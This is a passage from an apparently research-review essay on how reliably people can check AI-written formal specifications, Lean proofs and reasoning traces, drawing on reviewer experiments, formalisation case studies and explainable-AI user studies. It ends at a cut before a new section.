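Suppose that 10% of the postconditions an AI system writes are wrong, and that a reviewer with the average accuracy in this experiment approves one of them. The reviewer approves 73.9% of correct postconditions and 51% of wrong ones, so the chance that an approved postcondition is wrong is

(0.10 × 0.51) / (0.10 × 0.51 + 0.90 × 0.739) ≈ 0.071

The approval has lowered the risk from 10% to about 7%. Requiring more approvals lowers it further if reviewers make their mistakes independently. This is what would happen to a batch of 1,000 postconditions:

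| Approvals required | Correct ones approved (of 900) | Wrong ones approved (of 100) | Share of approved that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| One | 665 | 51 | 7.1% |
| Two | 492 | 26 | 5.0% |
| Seven | 108 | 1 | 0.8% |

Seven reviewers would have to approve each postcondition independently to get the risk below 1%, and together they would reject 88% of the correct ones. Even a single reviewer rejects 235 correct postconditions while catching 49 wrong ones.

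The calculation for two or more reviewers is also optimistic, because their mistakes probably aren't independent. If they were, every wrong postcondition would be about equally hard to catch. In the experiment, 75% of participants caught the wrong postcondition for the function `any_int`, but only 10% caught the one for `common`. The exact percentages are unreliable, because each postcondition received only about 14 answers on average and these two come from a set that the researchers chose partly for its extreme results, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. A second reviewer will usually miss the error in `common` for the same reason as the first.

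For example, suppose each reviewer catches 10% of one half of the wrong postconditions and 88% of the other half. The average is still 49%, but two reviewers would both approve about 41% of the wrong postconditions, compared with 26% if their mistakes were independent. If their mistakes on correct postconditions remained independent, the risk that a postcondition is wrong would be nearly 8% after two approvals. This is higher than after one approval, because the second reviewer would reject a larger share of the correct postconditions than of the remaining wrong ones.

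Correct postconditions also vary in difficulty, which would bring the figure back down somewhat. For one function, `match_parens`, only 18% of participants recognised the correct condition. A second reviewer might help more by working differently, for example by trying to construct an output that the postcondition wrongly rejects.

The 10% starting point is only an assumption, and the experiment's conditions were far from ideal for an audit. Participants spent about two minutes on each question and had no colleagues to consult, but the functions were short and clearly documented. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did, but this would help an auditor less if the remaining mistakes were the subtle ones.

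### Reading and proving catch different errors

With more time and training, reviewers can find errors that machine checks have missed. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training language models to write Lean specifications for programming puzzles. Each puzzle gets two postconditions. One defines a right answer mathematically, and the other expresses the same condition in a form that Lean can run on test cases. A theorem states that the two agree for every valid input.

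One team member with Lean experience compared the files for 300 puzzles with the puzzles' descriptions, without using a language model. To record an error, the reviewer had to provide a test case that exposed it, a written analysis and a corrected file. This standard is far more demanding than a yes-or-no verdict and should prevent most false alarms.

These files had 14 known specification errors. The reviewer alone found nine of them, and in all nine cases the theorem already had a complete proof. The two postconditions contained the same misunderstanding of the puzzle, so they matched each other even though they didn't match the description. Three more errors showed up both in the review and in attempts to prove the theorem.

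The reviewer missed the other two, which only the proof attempts revealed. One was in a formula of this form:

∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B

The intended meaning was that, for every i below n, A is true exactly when B is. Lean groups the symbols differently:

∀ i, (i < n → A) ↔ B

When i isn't below n, the part in brackets is automatically true, so the formula requires B even then. The postcondition therefore rejected every output, even correct ones. Wang and colleagues point out that the text looks correct, as the Python version of the benefit rule did. Test cases couldn't expose the error because Lean runs them only on the other postcondition.

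The second missed error was in how the runnable postcondition compared distances. It used floating-point numbers, the approximate decimals that computers use. Lean's logic has no rules for reasoning about operations on these numbers, so no one could prove or disprove that the two postconditions agreed. A person checking the file against the puzzle could easily think the comparison looked sensible and miss the error.

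The reviewer's true catch rate is unknown because nobody planted these errors. The reviewer had found three of the five errors that proof attempts exposed, but five is a very small sample, and both methods may have missed others.

In a second review, two people checked 100 specifications from the newly trained models that had passed both the test cases and language-model judges. They found that 10 were wrong. All 10 had the right postcondition but allowed inputs that the puzzle ruled out, such as numbers outside the permitted range. Tests on random inputs had missed these errors because the inputs rarely reached the boundary where a restriction was missing.

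Both reviewers checked 20 of the 100 specifications, and they agreed on every one, including two that were wrong. They agreed much more than the postcondition experiment would suggest, and each error came with an input that anyone could check. But they worked from the same list of questions, so they could have overlooked the same things.

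## Following a proof step by step

A reader can confirm that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones and still not understand why the theorem is true. Researchers in mathematics education therefore separate validation (judging whether an argument proves its theorem) from comprehension (understanding how the argument works). For a formal proof, the kernel does the validation. Comprehension matters when someone wants to know whether the theorem needs all its assumptions, or whether the same argument would work in a slightly different case. It can also expose a bad formal statement. The faulty definition of prime numbers described earlier makes the "twin prime conjecture" provable in a few lines, and anyone who understood those lines would see that they had nothing to do with primes.

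### The same proof in prose and in Lean

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, gave their participants a short practice proof that the product of two odd numbers is odd. In slightly different words, it goes like this:

- Let m and n be odd.
- Then m = 2k + 1 and n = 2l + 1 for some integers k and l.
- So mn = (2k + 1)(2l + 1), and multiplying this out gives 4kl + 2k + 2l + 1. That equals 2(2kl + k + l) + 1, so mn is odd.

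In Lean, the proof can also take three lines, after a first line that states the theorem:

```
example (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) : Odd (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨l, hl⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨2*k*l + k + l, by rw [hk, hl]; ring⟩
```

`hm` and `hn` name the assumptions that m and n are odd. The first `obtain` line unpacks `hm` into a number k and the fact `hk` that m = 2k + 1, and the second does the same for n with a number l. The last line supplies the number 2kl + k + l and shows that doubling it and adding one gives mn, using `rw` to substitute the expressions for m and n and `ring` to do the algebra.

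The prose version leaves out some of its reasons. It doesn't define an odd number, though the second and third lines both depend on the definition. It also doesn't explain why k and l have to be different letters (with a single letter, the proof would cover only the case where m = n). A mathematician fills these gaps without noticing, but a beginner may fail to fill them.

The expression 4kl + 2k + 2l + 1 doesn't appear in the Lean version, because `ring` doesn't show the steps of its calculation. The text also doesn't show what remains to be proved after each command. A side panel in the editor displays this, as Bottoni, Cattaneo and Saçıkara (2025) describe in *Teaching "Foundations of Mathematics" with the Lean Theorem Prover*, but someone with only the printed file has to work out what remains.

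More powerful commands hide more of the reasoning. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (Tan, 2026) translates common commands into phrases a mathematician would use. For `simp` and `grind`, which search for a justification automatically, the translations include "details are left to the reader". Mathlib already contains the theorem about odd numbers, so the whole proof can be shortened to `exact hm.mul hn`, which looks the theorem up. This is as valid as the longer version but doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

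The longer versions don't explain much either. A better explanation might be that multiplying out (2k + 1)(2l + 1) gives four terms, all even except 1 × 1. Someone who sees this can also see why the product of ten odd numbers is odd.

### Students and mathematicians as judges of proofs

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) tested eight American undergraduates early in a course on writing proofs. Each student read four arguments, written by earlier students, for the theorem that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too. Selden and Selden considered only one of the four to be a proof.

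At first the students were right in 15 of their 32 judgements, wrong in 8 and unsure in 9. The interviewer, who also taught the course, then asked and answered questions without revealing which arguments were sound, and the students reread all four. By the end they were right in 26 cases (81%). All of them accepted the real proof, and they rejected the faulty arguments in 18 of 24 cases.

Selden and Selden compare the first result to guessing, but this counts every "unsure" as a failure. Of the 23 definite verdicts, 15 were right. The final 81% should be compared with 75%, which a student would have scored by rejecting all four arguments. The students in the study judged better than such a student would, since they didn't reject the real proof.

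The students had most trouble with an argument that supposed n² was a multiple of 3 and then wrote n = 3m, which is what it was meant to prove. Only two of the eight rejected it on first reading. One student liked it and said she "could see it better than the rest". Students mostly looked for local mistakes, such as one letter with two meanings, and the algebra after n = 3m is correct. Only two students noticed that the argument proved the converse of the theorem, and they were the only two who had proved the theorem themselves before reading the four arguments.

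Inglis and Alcock gave the same four arguments and two new ones to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University.

| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Divisibility by 3, with muddled cases | 0 | 9 |
| Divisibility by 3, the one Selden and Selden call a proof | 7 | 11 |
| Divisibility by 3, with an unexplained step | 5 | 4 |
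| Divisibility by 3, assuming the conclusion | 0 | 11 |
| Formula for the integral of 1/x | 6 | 11 |
| Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1 | 0 | 8 |

The first, fourth and last of these arguments each contain a clear mistake. The last, for example, relies on the claim that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3.

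The mathematicians rejected all three arguments every time. The students caught the mistake in only 26 of 54 judgements (48%), and they accepted the clearly wrong arguments slightly more often than the other three, so their verdicts did little to separate the two groups. The programmers who judged AI-written postconditions caught a similar share of the wrong ones, but they accepted most of the correct ones.

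The mathematicians disagreed about the remaining three arguments. Five of the 12 rejected the one that Selden and Selden call a proof, and one of them complained that its parts were in the wrong order and poorly explained. They split evenly on the integral. One mathematician worried that the argument left the definitions of e and the logarithm unclear, which matters because some definitions of the logarithm start from this integral.

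The unexplained step goes from n × n = 3x straight to "3 divides n". This follows from the standard theorem that a prime dividing a product must divide one of its factors, but the argument doesn't mention the theorem. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, had earlier shown this argument to eight mathematicians. All of them hesitated, and five eventually rejected it. They saw how to fill the gap but didn't know whether a student on that course was allowed to assume the theorem.

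The groups were small and the arguments short, but the results suggest that mathematicians agree about outright errors and disagree about how much a proof may leave out. A proof assistant settles the second kind of disagreement by imposing one standard, since the file must either cite the theorem about primes or use a command that finds it. That standard may not suit the reader, however. Mathlib has a lemma that covers the whole exercise, and a student who cited it would have a valid Lean proof, but a grader would probably give it no marks.

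### How experts check a step

Inglis and Alcock also tracked their participants' eyes. The two groups took about the same time to read, but students spent 55% of that time looking at formulas, and mathematicians spent 45%. The mathematicians' eyes moved between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students, and most of the extra movements were back and forth between neighbouring lines. In the argument about primes, the difference between the groups was largest where a line needed a reason that the text didn't give. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were trying to work it out.

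Readers of a Lean proof don't have to do this search, because each step either includes its reason or contains a command that finds one. But to understand a step that uses a command, they still have to work out what the command found.

Weber asked his eight mathematicians to think aloud, so he could record how they checked individual claims. They read Selden and Selden's four arguments and as many as they had time for of four harder ones, all about number theory, which none of them specialised in. Altogether they considered 225 claims. They accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20 and couldn't decide about 6. In the other 77 cases they were unsure at first and then satisfied themselves that the claim was right:

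| How they satisfied themselves | Claims |
|---|---|
| Worked out something close to a full proof | 15 |
| Found an informal reason | 33 |
| Looked only at examples | 19 |
| Other ways | 10 |

One mathematician, judging whether 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8 for every even a, tried a = 2, got 10, and accepted the claim. Another squared 5, 6, 7, 8 and 24 before accepting a general statement about the remainders of squares. Both claims are true, and Weber points out that mathematicians who searched for counterexamples seemed to choose their cases using what they knew about numbers. But testing a few cases is much less thorough than checking every inference. Four of the eight mathematicians also couldn't decide whether a proof published in the *American Mathematical Monthly* was valid, because they were unsure about a single step.

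### What formalisation found in a published proof

Checking a proof by example can easily miss a step that fails only occasionally. Tan found such a step while formalising a 2025 mathematics journal paper by Hölzl, Kleine and Stephan. The paper disproves most cases of Ramaekers's conjecture, a claim about lists of whole numbers that add up to zero.

At one point the proof depends on 101 and 10y − 1 having no common factor. The paper's reason is that 101 is prime and 10y − 1 is larger than 101. That doesn't follow, because a prime can divide a larger number, as 101 divides 202. In the paper, y is ℓ! × t, where ℓ! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to ℓ, ℓ is at least 11, and t is greater than 101. A reader who sets ℓ to 11 and tries t = 102, 103, and so on will find no common factor for the first 88 values. At t = 190, however, 101 divides 10y − 1, and the step fails.

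A reader who tested a few values would probably have accepted the step, and the journal's referees presumably missed the error too. Lean's kernel can't accept the step, because the conclusion doesn't follow from the reason the paper gives. The theorem still holds, and Tan repaired its proof by making 101 a factor of y, so that 10y − 1 is always one less than a multiple of 101.

Tan reports many other errors and omissions in the paper, as well as conditions that the proof never used. One paper can't show how common such errors are. But the AnnalsChallenge team found that seven of 50 theorems in a leading journal were false as printed, and the steps of published proofs probably aren't much more reliable than the statements.

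### Belief through reading and reuse

In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that people believe theorems because mathematicians read the proofs, explain them to colleagues, simplify them and use the results in other work, not because someone has checked every inference. A serious error would probably come to light during this process. Formal proofs that programs are correct are so long and dull that nobody would do any of this with them. The three therefore concluded that people could not come to believe such proofs in the same way.

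Mathematicians' own accounts support the first part of this argument. Weber quotes William Thurston, who was puzzled as a graduate student to find that much of what his field accepted might have no written source. But when he doubted an idea, he could ask people, who would explain it or refer him to someone who could.

Users of proof assistants can reply that nobody needs to read a long proof for errors once the kernel has checked it, so people can concentrate on the audit surface. Studies of expert readers support this reply. The mathematicians Weber studied accepted more than half of all claims without comment. Mathematicians' collective judgement over many years is surely better than one person's in an afternoon, but it still depends on somebody eventually looking closely at the line with the error. The reply works less well for comprehension, because a kernel check doesn't give anyone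 an idea to use elsewhere.

Formal proofs can also go through their own social process. At least two maintainers review each contribution to Mathlib before merging it. Tan has contributed four sets of lemmas from this project, which anyone can now use in other proofs. Tan also describes a large collaboration that formalised a generalisation of a 1966 theorem by Lennart Carleson. Soon after finishing, contributors reduced a constant in the result from 2^(443a³) to 2^(44a³). To do that, somebody presumably had to understand how the formal proof used the constant.

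Tan thinks that most AI-written proofs can't support this sort of work and calls them "write-only". One example is a Lean proof, written mainly by GPT-6 Astra, that settles a case of Ramaekers's conjecture that the 2025 paper left open. Tan's criticisms include a function called `a` that returns its input unchanged, and a step that uses an indirect command where a plain rewrite would have made its purpose obvious. Tan still managed to rework the proof without AI help and confirm the result, so a specialist could evidently read it. These opinions about readability come from one expert, who wrote the original formalisation entirely by hand and strongly prefers that approach, and not from a test with readers.

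People can also turn an AI system's argument into ordinary mathematics, as a group of mathematicians did with OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Other mathematicians could then read, question and build on their version in the way De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had in mind. But the quick acceptance of the result doesn't show how many mathematicians followed the proof themselves rather than trusting others who had.

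### Lean behind the page

Several recent projects use Lean to help people with proofs written in ordinary language. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a language model writes a Lean proof that follows a written one, with links between the two. The reader sees the written proof and chooses a number. The system then runs the Lean proof on that number to show each step worked out.

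One of their theorems is that x² − 1 is never prime if x is a whole number greater than 2. A reader can move a slider to x = 2, where x² − 1 is 3, which is prime, and the system marks the steps that fail. The expression x² − 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1), but at x = 2 the first factor is 1, so the factorisation no longer shows that the number is composite. The reader learns why the theorem requires x to be greater than 2, which they could not learn just from knowing that the kernel accepted the proof.

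Sixteen computer science undergraduates studied one pair of theorems with this system and another pair with a written proof and the Gemini chatbot. They then answered questions from memory. An instructor who didn't know which tool they had used compared their descriptions of the proofs, and preferred those written after using the system in 77.5% of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90% for the other. On the remaining questions, the average score was 2.59 out of 3 with the system and 1.67 with the written proof and chatbot. Students were no better with the system at putting scrambled steps back in order.

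The advantage may have come from speed. Students looked at about 11 examples with the system but asked the chatbot only three or so questions. Kambhamettu and colleagues reply that the Lean proof made fast exploration possible.

All the proofs in the study were correct, so it can't show whether the system helps people catch errors. The system might sometimes make errors harder to catch. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link between the prose and the Lean proof could produce wrong worked examples, which readers might trust because of the formal backing. They examined one of the study's proofs and found that the system had correctly identified 19 of the 22 logical dependencies between steps.

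*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks proofs students write themselves. A student types a proof or uploads a photo of a handwritten one. Language models translate it into Lean, and the student gets feedback in ordinary language on each step. The translation could easily fix a flawed argument without the student noticing, so the student would receive approval for reasoning they never wrote. To make this easier to notice, the interface shows how the system interpreted each step. Guo and colleagues ran a study with 23 participants alongside a classroom deployment to test whether students could use the feedback to improve their proofs. The students didn't need to know any Lean, but they could open the code.

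Bottoni and colleagues taught Lean to five first-year volunteers at the University of Zurich in eleven sessions during a course on the foundations of mathematics. On the first exercise sheet, the volunteers had scored about the same as the other students, 18.7 against 18.2 out of 20. In the final exam they averaged 46 out of 60, while the roughly 35 other students averaged 34.9.

That is a large difference, but students who volunteer for eleven extra sessions may be keener than their classmates, and any extra practice might have helped. In interviews, students had to prove four statements on paper. The five Lean students averaged 28.8 out of 48, and four students who hadn't learned Lean averaged 24. Even on a logic question designed to favour the Lean students, they averaged only 4.8 out of 12, compared with 4 for the others.

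These tests measured how well students wrote proofs on paper, and the *Explorable Proofs* study measured how well they understood proofs in prose. No one appears to have published an experiment that measures how well people can follow a Lean proof. Researchers could test this by asking readers which assumption a particular step uses, what would fail without that assumption, or whether the Lean proof follows the same argument as a prose one. They couldn't ask readers to find the invalid step, as Selden and Selden did, because the kernel rejects any proof that has one.

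## How explanations change readers' judgement

Explainable AI research tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who use them. Its experiments have involved several times as many readers as the studies of formal notation described so far. Some test whether people who have seen an explanation can predict what a system will do. Others test whether people notice the system's mistakes, or whether they make better decisions with the explanation than without it. An explanation that does well on one of these tests can do badly on another.

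### Seeing how a model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 participants across four experiments estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and added up the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms, at $350,000 each, and the floor area, at $1,000 per square foot. Another used eight features. All participants saw the apartment's details and the model's predicted price, but only some saw the amounts used to calculate it.

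In the first experiment, people who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment was invented, with three bathrooms and only one bedroom. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 each for the second and third bathrooms, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the $350,000 figure had the information they needed to spot the problem, but they corrected the price less than participants who couldn't see it. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices closer to the US median.

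Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the model's workings again made people correct the price less if they had no warning, but made no significant difference if they had one. There was also no difference in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. An auditor could easily write down an estimate first too, but warnings work only if someone, or some program, can already tell which cases are unusual.

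The researchers themselves used the model's workings to design the strange apartments. They looked at the amounts and worked out where the model would go wrong, which would have been harder from its output alone. They were searching for failures, while their participants were judging one apartment at a time. The participant in the capture-the-flag experiment who imagined a robot trying to get caught took the same approach as the researchers.

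### Explanations and agreement

Many earlier studies found that people make more accurate decisions when an AI system explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake scored 51% on their own and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87%. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood the explanation.

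Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who received the AI's advice also saw its confidence level. Some saw an explanation too, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer to the logic question.

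On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and people who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the overall effect was small. On the book reviews, they seemed to help when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easy to see.

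The arguments for the logic questions may have misled people because they were well written. One of the researchers prepared a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, so when the AI chose a wrong answer, the reader saw a competent case for it.

### What people prefer and how well they judge

Readers may prefer an explanation that doesn't improve their judgement. In one version of the logic task, the AI also argued for its second choice when it was unsure. Of the people who saw this version, 63% said the AI's help was useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. However, the two groups were about equally accurate.

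*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports a case where people preferred the less helpful of two explanations. Participants looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time, and explained it either by listing the main ingredients it had recognised or by showing four photographs of meals it considered similar.

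Most participants (63%) preferred the AI that listed ingredients to the one that showed photographs, and they also trusted it more. When the AI was right, participants were about equally accurate with either explanation. When it was wrong, they gave the right answer 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% with photographs.

Of the two, the ingredient lists are closer to a formal trace, because they give premises from which a conclusion about fat follows. In one case, the simulated AI mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon. A meal of avocados and bacon would be fatty, so someone who checked only the inference would approve it. The reader had to compare the list with the photograph to catch the mistake.

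Explanations raised overall accuracy in this experiment from 68% to 74%. But people without any advice scored only 46%, so agreeing with the AI more often was enough to improve a score, as Bansal and colleagues had warned. Even with explanations, people did no better than the AI alone.

The result also depended on what the researchers asked people to do. In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues had 183 people predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own. Most (62%) preferred the photographs, and they predicted equally well with either explanation. A developer who ran only this test would have found no difference in performance and wrongly concluded that users would prefer the photographs.

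A smaller study may help explain this. Eleven people gave their own answers while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the photographs, like the people in the prediction test. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. Something similar may have happened in Kaufman and Murali's study of AI-written postconditions. Ten programmers who thought aloud judged 39 of 50 postconditions correctly (78%), compared with an average of about 61% in the main experiment. The comparison is loose, because everyone in the think-aloud sessions also had an exact comment to read. Still, it would be easy to try asking auditors to explain each step to a colleague.

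### Logic programs as lessons

Few explainable-AI experiments have used explanations that start out in a formal language. Stephen Muggleton and his co-workers have run some that do, using logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules that a computer can execute. In an early experiment, people classified new examples more accurately after studying a logic program that a computer had learned from earlier examples.

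Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, then tested whether such rules could also do harm. They taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses, in which players win by claiming three cells on one island or three cells with the same resource. A computer had learned a winning strategy for the ordinary game. This is a slightly simplified version of its rule for a player, X, who can win in two moves. `Before` and `After` stand for the board before and after X's next move:

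```
win_in_two(Before, After) :-
    move(Before, After),
    pairs(After, x, 2),
    pairs(After, o, 0).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and the commas between conditions mean "and". A pair is two of one player's marks in a line whose third cell is empty. The rule is therefore to make a move that gives X two pairs and leaves O with none. O can block only one of the pairs, and X wins by completing the other.

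An older program had learned the strategy without the concept of a pair. Its version of this rule amounts to "make a move after which O can't win at once and every reply leaves you a winning move". To apply it with four cells empty, a player might have to imagine four replies and three further moves after each, which makes 12 final boards. A player who has the concept of a pair can instead count the pairs on a single board.

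Ai and colleagues measured the effect of an explanation by the difference it made to people's accuracy on new positions:

effect = accuracy after studying the explanation − accuracy without it

Studying the explanation helped people when the rules were short and easy to carry out in one's head. When they weren't, people who had studied it did significantly worse than people who had taught themselves. Ai and colleagues call the range in which rules are helpful the cognitive window. It has one limit on how complex the rules are and another on how much a person must keep in mind while applying them. An early system for learning chess endgames had already kept each definition to about seven clauses, because psychologists thought that short-term memory could hold about seven items.

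The learners saw English text and pictures generated from the rules, not code, so unfamiliar notation can't have caused the harm. Putting a difficult rule into English therefore won't necessarily make it usable. The capture-the-flag experiments support this, since replacing symbols with English words made no significant difference. But learning to play a game differs from auditing, because a learner who finds the rules confusing can ignore them and work out a strategy independently, while an auditor has to decide whether the rules are right.

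### Finding errors in AI reasoning text

Recent experiments have moved from explanations of simple models to the reasoning text that language models produce. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats for this text. Each of 50 people recruited through university classes checked one problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the traces, which averaged about four steps, so picking a step at random would have found the error about a quarter of the time.

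One format was little more than a direct answer. These are the results for the other five:

| Format | Preferred it overall | False alarms | Located the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Step-by-step text chosen by majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| List of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

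The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, led to more false alarms than plain text and made errors much harder to locate. Lim and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor guide to how well a format helps readers check reasoning.

The samples are small, however. The plan format beat plain text by 13 votes to 11. False alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% could be 2 and 5 people out of 26. The difference in locating errors is more convincing, since rates of 95.5% and 57.1% would be something like 21 people out of 22 and 12 out of 21.

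People also judged the formats more accurately than the overall vote suggests. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to detect, people most often chose plain text. For locating errors, they most often chose the list of smaller problems, which came second in the test. Its score isn't quite comparable with plain text's, because it included planted errors in a set of factual questions where the plain text had none. So a developer who wants to know whether a format helps with checking should at least ask people about checking, not just which format they like.

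*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which errors readers notice. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a situation, a language model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning for it. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact, and in the rest they removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

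| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |

The last column uses the formula from the beginning, with 15.5% as the false alarm rate. For missing steps, readers were only slightly better than the programmers who judged postconditions, at about 0.6. Even these figures may overstate how well readers detected errors, because participants didn't have to identify the error, and some may have objected to something else.

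Readers who missed an error trusted the model about as much as those who had read intact reasoning. Park and colleagues point out that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state, which would be reasonable if the step was sound. Missing steps were also the most common of the three errors in ordinary model output.

Participants reported an error less often when the reasoning used confident words such as "definitely" (40.5%) than when it used hesitant ones such as "perhaps" (50.4%), but their trust in the model hardly changed. These percentages appear to include intact reasoning, since the average for flawed reasoning alone was about 58%. A confident tone may therefore have made people less inclined to object to anything, as well as less likely to notice real errors. The effect was largest for missing steps, so fewer false alarms probably don't explain all of it.

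AI checkers also had trouble with missing steps, and their performance depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. With a general instruction, they caught 31% of missing steps and raised false alarms on 20% of intact reasoning. Describing the possible kinds of error raised the catch rate to 79% without adding false alarms. Telling them to look specifically for missing steps raised it to 90%, but mostly because they objected more often, and false alarms rose to 50%. Their ability to tell flawed reasoning from intact reasoning, measured by d′, was about 0.3 with the general instruction, 1.6 with the description, and 1.3 with the narrower instruction.

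### The traces that readers rated highest

Developers often train small language models on the reasoning of larger ones. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked whether the best traces for training are also the easiest to read. They trained four models on several kinds of trace for questions about overlapping dates, such as which job someone held while working somewhere else. Traces from DeepSeek R1, a model known for long reasoning, gave the best results for three of the four models.

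One hundred people rated the traces from 1 to 5, with 25 people rating each of four kinds. The R1 traces scored lowest, at 3.46, for being easy to follow without confusion. Traces generated by a simple algorithm and guaranteed to be correct scored highest, at 4.84. Summaries and explanations of the R1 traces scored in between.

People disliked a language model's free-form prose and liked text that an algorithm had generated by fixed rules, but the algorithm's traces weren't formal. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), a fuller account of the work, prints some of them. Each consists of two English sentences from a template, the first naming the relation between the dates, such as "during", and the second quoting the facts needed for the answer. People might well rate two sentences of logical symbols very differently, so the result may not weaken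 the argument for prose that ordinary people can read it.

The study also measured only ratings and didn't require participants to find errors, so the high scores don't show that these traces are easier to audit. In one example, the question is what position the French politician Gilbert Collard held while he was a member of the European Parliament. The short trace gives the dates when he was general secretary of his party, the National Rally, but leaves out when he was in the European Parliament and why his other roles don't count. The R1 trace goes through the alternatives at tedious length, but it shows that party membership might also count as a "position", an ambiguity an auditor would want to know about.

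Raters nevertheless gave the algorithm's traces 4.72 for having no major gaps, and the R1 traces 3.33. They could see all the facts and fill in the missing comparison themselves, so the high score may not have been a mistake. But Park and colleagues' results suggest that readers would often overlook a gap that mattered.

A model trained on these tidy traces doesn't necessarily use them to reach its answers. One small model answered 52.9% of questions correctly after training on correct traces and 63.9% after training on deliberately wrong ones. A larger model did slightly better with correct traces. Bhambri and colleagues made the wrong traces from the same template as the correct ones, so they already have what they need to test whether readers can tell them apart.

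### What changes when the trace is formal

The apartment experiments are the closest of these to an audit of a formal trace, because participants saw exactly the amounts the model used to calculate the price. Their result can't be due to an unfaithful explanation. An official who carefully checks each step of R ∧ (O ∨ D) could make the same mistake as those participants, and forget to ask whether the office wants to refuse a disabled newcomer.

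The highlighted words in Bansal and colleagues' study are less like a formal trace, because in most cases a separate method estimated which words influenced the AI, and such estimates can be wrong. A trace that a computer executed to get the answer doesn't have this weakness. But the difference may not matter much to readers, since people did no better when a researcher chose the words by hand.

A formal language also changes which errors people have to find. In a machine-checked proof, the kernel rejects any inference with a missing step, so the error that readers of prose were worst at noticing can't occur there. It can still occur in a specification, like the drug rule that doesn't mention time or the postcondition for `common` that doesn't require all the shared items. Solvers can often detect contradictory premises, but they don't detect invented facts, such as the claim that Pakistan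 contains Afghanistan. Machine checking therefore removes some errors that people notice fairly well and leaves some that they tend to miss.

Formulas don't contain words like "definitely" or "perhaps", so a model can't use them to sound confident. Software that displays a formula could have a similar effect to confident wording, for example by showing a green tick and the word "verified", but none of these experiments tested that.

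For research on formal traces, the most useful part of Bansal and colleagues' study is its comparison between explaining the AI's answer and showing its confidence. Showing confidence worked as well, so an experiment that compares a formal trace with no information could make the trace look more useful than it is. LINC, which translates each question several times and takes a vote, would allow a fairer test. One group could see the full formal trace, and another only the answer and the number of translations that led to it. If the second group caught as many wrong answers, with no more false alarms, the trace would not be helping readers to audit.

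## Checking without reading the formal language

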